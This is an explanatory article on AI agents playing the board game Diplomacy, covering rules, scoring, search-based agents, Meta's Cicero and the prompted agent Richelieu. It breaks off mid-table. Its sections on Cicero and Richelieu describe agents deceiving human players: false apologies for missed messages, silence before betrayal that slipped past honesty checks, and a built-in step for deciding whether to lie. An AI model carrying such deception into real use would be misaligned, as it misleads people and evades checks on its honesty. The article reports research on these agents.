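# Prompted and fine-tuned language models in the game of Diplomacy

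## The game, the kinds of agent and how play is scored

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game designed by Allan B. Calhamer that first appeared in 1959. Each player commands one of Europe's great powers in the years before the First World War and tries to control more than half of the map's key provinces. Nobody can do this without some help from other players, so the players negotiate, but the rules don't bind them to their promises. Work on programs that play Diplomacy goes back to the 1980s. Language models, which are trained on large bodies of text to produce more text, came to the game much later. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model for negotiation with a separate planning system for moves. Researchers have since had general-purpose language models play from instructions alone (prompting) or trained them further on game data (fine-tuning).

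### The rules

The board divides Europe into 75 land and sea provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each supply centre supports one unit, either an army or a fleet. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria and Turkey each start with three centres and three units, and Russia starts with four of each. The other twelve centres start empty. A player who controls 18 centres wins. If nobody does, the surviving players can agree to a draw. Draws are common among experienced players because they tend to ally against the leader.

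A year of play has a spring turn and a fall turn. Each begins with negotiation, in which players may meet in private, make announcements, threaten, spread rumours or lie. Players then secretly write an order for each of their units, and all reveal their orders at once. The game uses no dice, so once the players have drawn their powers at random, the orders alone determine what happens.

Each unit can be given one of four orders. It can hold its position or move to an adjacent province, which is an attack if another unit is already there. A fleet at sea can convoy an army across the water. A unit can also stay where it is and support another unit's move or defence, provided that it could itself have moved to the province in question. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a series of matches between language models, explains that each unit counts for one, each valid support adds one, and the higher total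 wins. If the totals are equal, no unit enters the province, so a unit can never force out another without support.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small battle over Burgundy, which is empty. France has an army next to it in Paris, Germany has one next to it in Munich, and both order a move in. The two sides are equally strong, so both armies stay where they are. If France also orders an army in Marseilles to support the move from Paris, it has two against one and its army enters Burgundy. Italy can prevent this by ordering an army in neighbouring Piedmont to attack Marseilles. The attack is too weak to take the city, but it cancels the support, because a unit attacked from elsewhere cannot help in a battle next door (players say the support is "cut"). Burgundy is then back to one against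 one and stays empty.

Germany kept France out only because Italy helped. The French orders also had to match each other exactly. If the army in Marseilles had supported a move to Burgundy while the army in Paris went to Picardy, the support would have had no effect. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of online games, points out that a single player often has too few units near the critical province. The missing support then has to come from another player's army. The rules let a player support anyone's unit, and the recipient cannot refuse.

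A unit that loses its province must retreat to a free adjacent one or leave the board. It cannot retreat to the province its attacker came from, or to one that a tie has just left empty. Supply centres change hands only after the fall turn. Players with more units than centres then remove the extra units, and those with fewer may build new ones, but only in vacant home centres that they still control. A power whose home centres are all occupied therefore cannot build that year, even if it has captured a new centre.

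In full-press Diplomacy, players freely exchange private and public messages, while in no-press Diplomacy, also called Gunboat (as in *AI Finds A Way*, 2026), they send none. No-press players can still communicate through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes players who propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit or give hints through impossible orders. For example, Russia might order an army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London. The army cannot reach London, but France may take the order as a suggestion to attack England.

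### The number of possible orders

Paquette and colleagues count an average of about 26 possible orders per unit, so a player with six units has $26^6$, or roughly 309 million, combinations of orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) puts the most units one player can have at 17, because the game ends when a player gains an eighteenth centre. A player with 17 units has $26^{17}$, or about $10^{24}$, combinations.

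Papers on Diplomacy often quote a much larger range, from $10^{21}$ to $10^{64}$ choices per turn. This range comes from Anthony and colleagues, who counted the legal orders in 21,831 human games, and it covers the orders of all seven players together. On the first turn, 22 units with about ten orders each give $10^{22.3}$ combinations. The median movement phase has $10^{45.8}$, and the largest in the data has $10^{64.3}$. By comparison, a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves per turn. This overstates the difference a little, because many combinations of orders lead to the same position (a support for a move that nobody makes changes nothing), but no program can go through even one player's options in the middle of a game.

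This is especially awkward for a language model because it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the orders it has already written limit which later ones make sense. DipNet, the neural network of Paquette and colleagues, was not a language model but also issued its orders unit by unit. Its accuracy in predicting human support orders fell from 40.3% for the first unit in the sequence to 32.2% for the sixteenth. A model that works from text also cannot see the map, so it must be told that Munich touches Burgundy or recall it from training. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote software whose prompts describe every unit's neighbours and nearest enemies and list all legal orders. The game engine still rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders.

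Players move simultaneously, so one who always does the same thing in the same position is easy to beat. Good play therefore has to be somewhat random. Anthony and colleagues found their agents easier to exploit when the agents sampled orders at a low temperature and so nearly always chose the most probable option.

### Ways of fitting a language model to the game

Researchers can change the text a model receives, its weights (the numbers that training sets), or the amount of computation per decision.

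A plain prompt changes only the model's input. The researcher writes a text containing the rules, the position and perhaps a list of legal orders, and a program turns the model's reply into orders. A scaffold also leaves the weights unchanged, but it adds a fixed sequence of prompts, a memory and some code, so that each step's output becomes part of the next step's input. In *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024), the model states who is friend or foe (social reasoning), writes down a medium-term aim (a sub-goal), criticises that aim using similar past positions (reflection), and only then negotiates and gives orders. Each turn takes several calls to the model instead of one. Both kinds of player are prompted agents, and the model underneath is the backbone. A scaffold's memory can grow from game to game, so a prompted agent may improve with experience although its weights never change.

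Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples, which might be orders or messages from human games or moves recommended by another program, and becomes more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model plays, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that preceded high ones. When Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet this way, they averaged two reward signals: a point for each supply centre gained or lost as it happened, and 34 points at the end for a win, split among the survivors in a draw. Rewarding centres gives the agent quick feedback but may teach it to grab them even when that damages an alliance. If only the final result is rewarded, it is hard to tell which of several hundred orders deserve the credit.

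Search at play time adds computation without changing the weights. It starts from a policy, the rule or probability distribution by which an agent chooses its orders in a position. Equilibrium search repeatedly computes each player's good replies to the others until the policies settle. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts from a policy that imitates human players. On every turn, the program takes the most probable sets of orders for each power and tries them against one another, playing two or three movement phases ahead to compare the results. It then shifts each power's probabilities towards the orders that would have done better. After 256 to 4,096 rounds, the program draws its own orders from the resulting policy. A turn took between 2 and 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

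A language model can also look ahead by writing out possible continuations in words. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this planning in text from systems in which an outside engine steers the model, and puts the earlier work on Diplomacy in the second group. The methods can easily be combined. Cicero had fine-tuned components and also searched during play, while Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used search in *DipLLM* to produce training examples, so most of the computation took place before the game began.

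### The one-against-six test and the sum-of-squares score

A win rate in Diplomacy means little without knowing who the other six players were. Researchers usually address this with a one-against-six test, in which the agent being tested plays one power and six copies of a single opponent play the rest. When the seven scores in a game add up to one, an agent exactly as good as its opponent averages 1/7, or about 14.3%. A score of 20% would be poor in a two-player game but is well above this baseline.

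The powers are unequal, so the agent should play each of them in turn. In the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won outright twice as often as Italy (7.2% against 3.6%).

Many games end without a winner, and the score then has to say how well each survivor did. The most common choice in this literature is the sum-of-squares score. If player $i$ holds $C_i$ supply centres at the end, the score is

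$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all seven players. Take a game that stops in this position:

| Power | Supply centres | Squared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12 | 144 | 50.3% |
| Turkey | 9 | 81 | 28.3% |
| Russia | 6 | 36 | 12.6% |
| England | 4 | 16 | 5.6% |
| Germany | 3 | 9 | 3.1% |
| Austria and Italy | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The squares add up to 286. France has 35% of the centres and gets half of the score. Under draw-size scoring, the main alternative, the five survivors would receive 20% each, so Germany, with three centres, would score as much as France. Under sum-of-squares scoring, France's score also depends on how the other centres are divided among its rivals. Taking one more centre from Turkey would raise it to 57.5%, while taking one from Germany would raise it to only 55.2%.

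A one-against-six result applies only to the two agents involved. It can mislead as a general ranking, because an agent that exploits a weak opponent well may not hold up against a strong one. Anthony and colleagues trained several agents by self-play and scored them by a different rule, in which a win earned a full point and survivors shared the point equally if time ran out. Against six copies of DipNet, FPPI-1 scored 26.4% and FPPI-2 only 19.4%. But FPPI-2 did far better when the two met, scoring 22.4% alone against six copies of FPPI-1, while FPPI-1 scored 4.5% alone against six copies of FPPI-2.

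Some tests of language models use a different scheme. Duffy and colleagues always had the tested model play France, to reduce variation between games, and had the same small model play the other six powers. Their score is the sum of the year the player survived to, its final number of centres and a bonus for an early win. This score can rank models within that set-up, but it cannot be converted into a sum-of-squares percentage.

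### What strategic competence can mean here

A final score mixes several skills. At least five matter in Diplomacy, and a model can have some of them without the others.

The most basic requirement is writing legal orders. The consequences of failure depend on the software as well as the model. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and negotiation tests, allows ten retries after an illegal move and then counts the game as lost. Duffy and colleagues retry and then let the unit hold, so the same mistake wastes one order. Practice may help. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an analysis of a model trained on Diplomacy, includes the hypothesis that trouble with the order-submission tool declines during training.

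Tactical coordination means making the orders work together. A model can give legal orders for a whole game and still order support for moves that none of its units is making. The share of support orders that succeed is a reasonable measure of coordination, though it also depends on the opponents.

In the battle for Burgundy, the French plan was sound only if Italy did not attack Marseilles, so France had to guess Italy's move. Predicting other players is therefore a separate skill from tactics, and no-press games test it as much as full-press games do. Search-based agents predict moves by calculating likely replies, while a scaffold may ask the model what its neighbours intend and whether they are lying.

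Players also negotiate to change what the others will do. Yao and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rate the players' messages on six criteria, including how often others accept a player's proposals, whether the deals benefit both sides, and whether the messages consider the other player's perspective. A player with highly rated messages doesn't necessarily gain more centres. In tests by Duffy and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages, but by a statistically insignificant 0.65 points with them. The researchers suspected that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory.

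Long-range planning is probably the hardest of the five to isolate. In Anthony and colleagues' data, the median human game lasted 20 movement phases, or about ten years on the board, long enough for a useful ally to become the main threat. Guan and colleagues observed that language models tend to favour immediate gains and overlook, for instance, a distant power that is growing too strong. They added written sub-goals to correct this. It is difficult to tell from the final score whether the model then plans further ahead or merely plays better because it has more text to work from.

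## Cicero and the game-specific models before it

Cicero was the first program to reach human-level play in full-press Diplomacy, and researchers still compare newer agents with it. Richelieu and DipLLM have both played against it, although Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM in no-press games, which don't use Cicero's dialogue model. Most of Cicero's planning method comes from earlier no-press agents, and their failures explain much of its design.

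### DipNet: imitating human games

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 human games, two thirds of them full-press games with the messages left out. They trained DipNet to predict each player's orders from the board and the previous movement phase, which shows who has been helping or attacking whom. Given the orders a player had already written that turn, DipNet predicted the next one correctly 61.3% of the time. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time.

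DipNet beat the older hand-written programs. One DipNet won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, the best of those programs, while one Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets. Self-play with rewards then made DipNet stronger by one measure. One copy of the new version won 14.0% of its games against six copies of the old one, while one copy of the old version won 6.2% against six of the new.

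But the agent cooperated less effectively after training against copies of itself. Paquette and colleagues measured how often support for another power's unit was necessary for an attack or defence to succeed. The share fell from 10.2% for the imitation version to 5.3% after self-play, even though the self-play version offered such support more often. In human games, it was 7.7% without messages and 23.6% with private messages.

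### DORA: self-play without human data

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* introduced DORA, an agent that starts from random networks and learns only by playing itself, without any human games. One network proposes sets of orders, and another estimates each player's prospects in a position. On every turn, DORA runs an equilibrium search over the most probable proposals. The first network then trains on the orders the search selects, and the second trains on the expected values of those orders.

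An agent that starts from scratch may never find the right combination of orders. In one position from the paper, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders dislodge a French unit in Tyrolia, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore also takes good candidate sets of orders and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. If a changed version does better against the current equilibrium, DORA adds it to the candidates.

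This worked very well in a two-player variant, France against Austria. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction to reduce the influence of chance. With seven players, the results were much stranger. The table below includes SearchBot, Gray and colleagues' search agent, and a "human-started" agent that used nearly the same training method as DORA but began from networks trained on human games.

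| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did not score above 14.3% when alone against six SearchBots, and SearchBot did not do well alone against six DORAs, so neither was simply stronger than the other. The last two rows are the most informative because they compare two runs of the same method that differed only in random seed. Each run still did badly when alone against six copies of the other.

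The paper attributes this to the runs having settled on different conventions. For example, two neighbours may gain by attacking a third, with either one attacking and the other supporting. Both arrangements work, but the players must choose the same one because a support order has to match the move exactly. Copies of one agent learn to make the same choice. An agent that learned the other convention will support a move that is never made, or attack without support. The two conventions are incompatible even though each can be an equilibrium, meaning that no single player gains by departing from it.

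Chess programs don't have this problem because an equilibrium strategy in a balanced two-player zero-sum game does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With seven players who need one another's help, there is no such guarantee, and more computation won't provide one. Mismatched support is a likely mechanism, but the experiment did not observe it directly, since the scores don't show which conventions differed. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) later found, consistent with this explanation, that DORA's most probable order matched the human's only 29.1% of the time, against 37.8% for the human-started agent.

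### Anchor policies and piKL-Hedge

If an agent drifts away from human habits, one remedy is to make drifting costly. Jacob and colleagues did this with piKL-Hedge, a form of equilibrium search that uses an anchor policy, meaning a model of human-like play. In practice the anchor is a network trained to imitate human games. Each player in the search tries to maximise its expected value minus a penalty, which grows with the distance between its policy and the anchor. Xu and colleagues write the resulting rule as

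$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\{\beta \log \tau(a) + Q(a)\}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the anchor's probability for action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the action's expected value given what the other players are currently likely to do. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the anchor counts.

In an invented example, Italy can either keep the peace with Austria or attack. Human players here keep the peace 80% of the time and attack 20%. The search assigns peace a value of 1 and an attack a value of 3, in arbitrary units. With $\beta = 1$, peace gets a weight of $0.8 \times e^1 = 2.17$ and the attack gets $0.2 \times e^3 = 4.02$, so Italy attacks with probability $4.02 / 6.19$, or 64.9%. With $\beta = 0$, the human frequencies have no effect and the probability of attack rises to 88.1%. With $\beta = 2$, it falls to 31.6%.

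At $\beta = 3$, Italy attacks only 10.3% of the time, less often than the humans do, even though attacking is the better move. A large $\beta$ exaggerates the anchor's preferences instead of reproducing them. The original algorithm of Jacob and colleagues avoids this by also dividing the exponent by the weight, which they call $\lambda$. After many rounds, this leaves $\tau(a) \exp\{Q(a)/\lambda\}$, the form Cicero also uses.

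| Weight ($\beta$ or $\lambda$) | Chance of attack, rule above | Chance of attack, original form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 100% (in the limit) |
| 1 | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 32.7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 23.4% |

In the original form, an agent with a small weight purely pursues value, and one with a very large weight purely imitates (20% here). Jacob and colleagues tried several weights in no-press games. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network did. Against six copies of that network, it scored 1.4 times what a seventh copy would. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the agent scored about 5% higher than search without any penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. So a slight pull towards human play made the agent stronger, though its opponents were imitation networks, against which a good model of human habits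 should help most.

### Diplodocus: self-play that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues had applied the penalty only while choosing orders. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built it into training. Its agent, Diplodocus, learns much as DORA does, but anchors every equilibrium it computes in self-play to human play. It therefore learns what a position is worth when the other players act sensibly and roughly as people do.

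Human players also vary in how much they rely on habit or calculation, so Diplodocus draws a new $\lambda$ for every player in each round of the search, from 0.0001 to 0.1. It uses the lowest value for its own orders, except on the first turn, when a higher $\lambda$ makes its openings more varied and more like those of humans.

Two versions trained with different ranges of $\lambda$, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, played in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, and they ranked first and third by rating among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

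The standard errors are three to four points, so these results don't show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, as the researchers acknowledge. One person averaged 22% over 57 games. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. DORA scored just below the 14.3% baseline, so its conventions made it a mediocre player among people but not a hopeless one.

Three expert players then reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which one, and an expert who preferred Diplodocus-High called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". They agreed much more about DORA, which tended to start fights with too many neighbours. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack, an easy mistake for an agent that had only played against copies of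 itself.

Diplodocus stayed close to human play but still used unconventional strategies. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who also worked on Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. This left the border with France weak, but most French players did not attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus took one of Austria's home centres, then built fleets and gave Austrian units support they didn't need, apparently as an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Zijlstra has since adopted some of its ideas, such as giving up home centres to seize safer regions, but still finds the German opening too risky.

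### How Cicero works

Cicero adds conversation to anchored planning. A planner chooses the orders, and a language model turns the plan into messages, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, 2022).

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters and was first trained on text from the internet. Meta's researchers then fine-tuned it on 40,408 games, containing almost 13 million messages, from the site webDiplomacy. The model learned to predict a player's next message from the conversations so far, the position, recent orders and the player's rating. A model that only does this can at best talk like the people in its data, and it may propose moves that make no sense.

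The researchers therefore gave it another input, the intent, which is a set of planned orders for both the sender and the recipient. The human games weren't labelled with intents, and the orders players eventually gave were a poor substitute because people lie and change their minds. So the researchers trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations that appeared truthful. They then labelled each message with the orders this model predicted if the conversation ended there. On a small test set, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

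During a game, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of the orders Cicero currently plans to give and the orders it would most like the recipient to give, chosen from those the recipient might plausibly give. Cicero's messages therefore tend to be honest about its own plans and optimistic about the other player's. Experts judged messages from 126 situations and found 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

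The planner predicts the other players' moves with a form of piKL. For each player, an imitation network reads that player's exchange with Cicero and produces an anchor policy. Suppose that Cicero is Austria in the example above and Italy promises to keep the peace. The anchor's probability of an attack might fall from 20% to 5%. With $\lambda = 1$, the predicted chance of an attack then falls from 64.9% to 28.0%. It stays above the anchor's 5% because Italy would still gain by breaking the promise. Cicero's planner has no separate lie detector and relies on this balance between what players say and what would benefit them.

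In one of the paper's examples of this effect, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws its fleet. If England replies angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to move armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but not the armies.

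After predicting the other players' orders, Cicero chooses the orders that do best against them, with only a small penalty for departing from its own conversations. It updates the plan every time it sends or receives a message. The planner learned to estimate how good a position is through self-play. These training games had no messages because simulating millions of conversations would have taken too much compute. Instead, they used a single anchor for all seven players, which had learned from human games how players' orders tend to go together.

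Finally, a set of filters checks each message before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and together they caught 83% of it in a test on 362 examples. Another filter removes messages that contradict the plan. It caught about 65% of these and discarded 24% of all messages in its test. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and blocks those that would hurt Cicero, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. This filter seems only moderately accurate, since experts preferred its accepted messages to its blocked ones 62% of the time.

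### The human league test

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The games were anonymous, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and nobody told the players that a particular game included an AI. Over 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages to 82 opponents. It scored 25.8% on average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

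Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues stress that Cicero's score of 25.8% was more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. That comparison adds little, because the opponents' average follows directly from Cicero's score ($74.2 / 6 = 12.4$). A more useful baseline is 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, which Cicero beat by a wide margin. The ranking also shows that at least one regular player did better than Cicero.

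No in-game message suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero as an AI, although one player voiced a suspicion after a game. The short turns probably helped it go unnoticed, since people in a hurry also send odd messages. The test showed that the whole system worked against humans, but not how much of its score came from negotiation. Diplodocus had done about as well without exchanging messages, though against different people.

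### What Cicero's messages contributed

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. In a third of the games, the three talked normally. In another third, only messages about game actions got through, and in the rest, the software sent random messages from old human games.

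The content of the messages made hardly any difference. The best condition, which allowed only messages about game actions, yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% interval -0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more. The small effect of messages is good evidence that Cicero doesn't need conversation to play well against itself, but weaker evidence about human games, since seven copies of one program already play alike and may have less to discuss.

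The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four humans each, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero filled the other seats, and the players knew that they would face a bot. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 of the games, when about 14 wins would be expected if everyone were equally good. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than the humans with every power, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

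To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had the humans enter their planned orders before each negotiation and took Cicero's plans from its logs. A program extracted suggested moves from the messages, and a suggestion counted as successful if the recipient adopted a move that had not been in the original plan. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Both made such attempts in about 8% of their messages.

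This is the clearest sign that Cicero's advantage lay more in strategy than in communication. Its messages were not necessarily worse than those of humans, because people may discount a bot's advice whatever it says. By the end of a game, players could identify Cicero fairly well (an F-score of 0.81, where 1 would mean they caught every bot and accused no humans). They also marked 14.4% of its messages as suspected lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans.

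Yet Cicero seems to have broken its word less often. The program detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. These rates are unreliable, since only about half of the cases it flagged were genuine. The players' own labels are more direct evidence. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to other humans (about 2%) as deliberate lies.

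Counting false promises also misses what a player leaves unsaid. In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra says Cicero would stop writing to a player it was about to betray, because its candidate messages were honest about the plan and the filter for harmful messages rejected them all. Cicero could also go silent when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

If Cicero's plans still involved working with the player afterwards, it often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen a message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from humans who made the same excuse after going silent. The excuse was untrue, but it was about the past, and the checks on Cicero's honesty covered its planned orders. Players often forgave the move and went on cooperating.

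These are one developer's recollections, with no count of how often this happened, but they suggest that Cicero gained more from its handling of messages than the persuasion rates imply. However, Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn, and its planner did not represent the trust it might lose later. According to Zijlstra, the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

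## Richelieu: a prompted agent with social reasoning, sub-goals and reflection

A prompted agent uses a general-purpose language model to write both its messages and its orders, without Cicero's training data or planner. Richelieu, a prompted agent that Guan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, did slightly better than Cicero in its reported games. Simpler prompted agents had shown obvious weaknesses only a year earlier.

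### Welfare Diplomacy

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) had language models play a variant of the game that can reward peace. At the end of each year, players earn one welfare point for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of units. A power with five centres earns three points if it has two armies and five if it has none. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Seven players who trusted each other could divide up the neutral centres in the first year, disband all their units and collect points until the end. But an undefended centre is easy to take, so players who disarm need some way to deter an attack.

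The agents had a simple scaffold. On every turn, the prompt contained the rules, the position, the orders from the last three turns, the current turn's messages and summaries of older messages. The model replied with private reasoning, its intended orders and its messages to the other players. Games lasted ten game years, with three rounds of messages per turn, and the same model usually played all seven seats.

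The researchers measured cooperation as the seventh root of the product of the seven players' average points per year. If any player has no points, the score is zero, however many points the others have. The highest possible score is about 4.8, which requires four centres for Italy and five for every other power. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 scored higher than players who chose their orders at random, but many of the six models did not. Most of the six had little trouble writing legal orders, so the rules were not the main obstacle.

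Mukobi and colleagues then tested whether the peace would hold if one player tried to break it. Their "exploiter" played like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units or three years had passed. It then switched to FPPI-2, the no-press agent of Anthony and colleagues, and began seizing centres. Once it held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it returned to playing like GPT-4 and disbanded its units to collect points.

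A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The GPT-4 agents disarmed even when their neighbours were openly aggressive, kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had begun attacking, and failed to organise a joint defence. The researchers had first tried prompting a language model to act as the exploiter, but this worked much less well than using FPPI-2.

The variant's rules reward disarmament, which may partly explain this. In standard Diplomacy, GPT-4 did plan attacks, and in one game England decided to "play along with Germany" while preparing to turn on it. Still, the few standard games the researchers examined had far less conflict than games between humans usually do.

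Most games used more than three million prompt tokens, which limited the researchers to five games per condition. They ran only one game for each choice of exploiter. With so few games, the comparisons between models are rather uncertain, though the agents' written reasoning shows clearly enough how the exploiter succeeded.

The researchers also removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered. Some removals made Claude Instant 1.2, a small model, more cooperative, perhaps because a shorter prompt confused it less. In fewer tests on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, removals either made no difference or reduced cooperation. Longer instructions seem to help only a model that is good enough to use them, which matters for an agent like Richelieu that adds a lot of text. *DSGBench* (2025) includes the variant in a set of strategy games for language models, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take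 You?* (2026) uses it to test translation systems in games between English-speaking and German-speaking agents.

### One turn of Richelieu

Welfare Diplomacy's agents reasoned in a single reply, whereas Richelieu reasons in several steps. To see how the steps fit together, suppose Richelieu plays Austria, Russia has grown to nine centres, and Turkey has left Bulgaria almost undefended.

The turn begins with social reasoning. The model reads the position and the history of the game, then writes down its relationship with every other power and what each probably intends. In the example, it might conclude that Russia is heading for the Balkans and that Turkey, though not an ally, has as much to fear from Russia as Austria does.

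The model then uses these notes to write a sub-goal, which is meant to cover more than the current turn. For example, the model might decide to work with Turkey until Russia is no longer a danger, whereas a player who looks only at the current turn would probably take Bulgaria.

Before acting on this sub-goal, Richelieu searches its memory for similar positions from earlier turns and games. The memory also contains the sub-goals it chose in those positions and their results. The model uses these cases to criticise the new sub-goal and revise it if necessary. For instance, the search might turn up a game in which Austria attacked a weak Turkey and Russia ended up with most of the Turkish centres. That would be a reason to leave Bulgaria alone.

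Negotiation comes next. Before writing to another player, the model answers five questions about that player:

- Is the player lying?
- What does the player really intend?
- Is the player an enemy?
- Is it necessary to deceive the player?
- Should Richelieu change its relationship with the player?

Richelieu also keeps a credibility score for each other player, which helps the model decide how far to believe them. If Turkey promises to attack Sevastopol, the model can judge the promise by Turkey's record as well as its interests. The answers to the questions then guide Richelieu's message.

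After the negotiations, the model chooses orders that fit the position, the sub-goal and what it has learned from the other players. It then stores the turn in its memory, where later searches can find it. If Turkey did not attack Sevastopol after all, Richelieu has a reason to trust it less next time.

Cicero handles most of these tasks differently. Its planner computes how much a player would gain by breaking a promise, while Richelieu relies on a language model's estimate. Cicero bases its messages on orders it plans to give, whereas Richelieu has an explicit step for deciding whether to lie. Richelieu also has no equilibrium search, so its scaffold doesn't systematically test orders against the likely replies. If the model overlooks an attack on a supporting unit, the later steps may not catch the mistake.

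Guan and colleagues gave Richelieu, too, strategy advice in its prompts as well as the rules, so some of its skill comes from people who know how to play.

### Self-play that changes no weights

Guan and colleagues call the last part of their method self-play training. Richelieu agents play against each other, and the records of their games go into the memory. The training changes only this memory, which gives the agents many more positions to draw on during reflection.

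DORA also learned from self-play, but every game changed the weights of its networks. A lesson stored in weights affects all of the agent's later play, including in positions it has never seen, while a lesson in Richelieu's memory has an effect only if the search finds it and the model applies it to the current position. But Richelieu's method needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works with models available only as an online service.

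Richelieu's win rate improved with self-play on all four underlying models that Guan and colleagues tried: GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and iFlytek's Spark Desk. This is useful evidence that the memory helps, because an improvement on GPT-4 alone might have been due to some peculiarity of that model.

Other researchers disagree about how to classify Richelieu. Duffy and colleagues describe it as "self-play learning" and count it among the agents with training specific to Diplomacy. Xu and colleagues, who later re-created its techniques as a baseline for DipLLM, group it with prompt-based agents, which they consider limited by the abilities of the underlying model. Both descriptions are partly right, because Richelieu's weights are general but its memory contains only Diplomacy. An agent with a full memory has had far more preparation than a model playing for the first time.

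Self-play might also distort what Richelieu learns about the game, since its memory fills up with positions that its own style of play produces. DORA's conventions became so peculiar that it played badly even against another run of the same method. Richelieu is probably less vulnerable to this because its underlying language model was trained on a great deal of human writing, and because players in full-press games can agree in words on who attacks and who supports.

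### The games against Cicero

In the main experiment, Guan and colleagues had Richelieu and Cicero play full-press games together, with four Richelieu agents and three copies of Cicero in one setting and the numbers reversed in the other. Besides wins, they counted how often an agent finished with the most centres without winning, survived in a lower place, or lost all its centres.

| Seats | Richelieu's wins per seat | Cicero's wins per seat | Gap in points | Standard error, if 1,000 games |
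|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Richelieu, 3 Cicero | 6.83% | 6.03% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 3 Richelieu, 4 Cicero | 6.70% | 6.10% | 0.60 | 0.61 |

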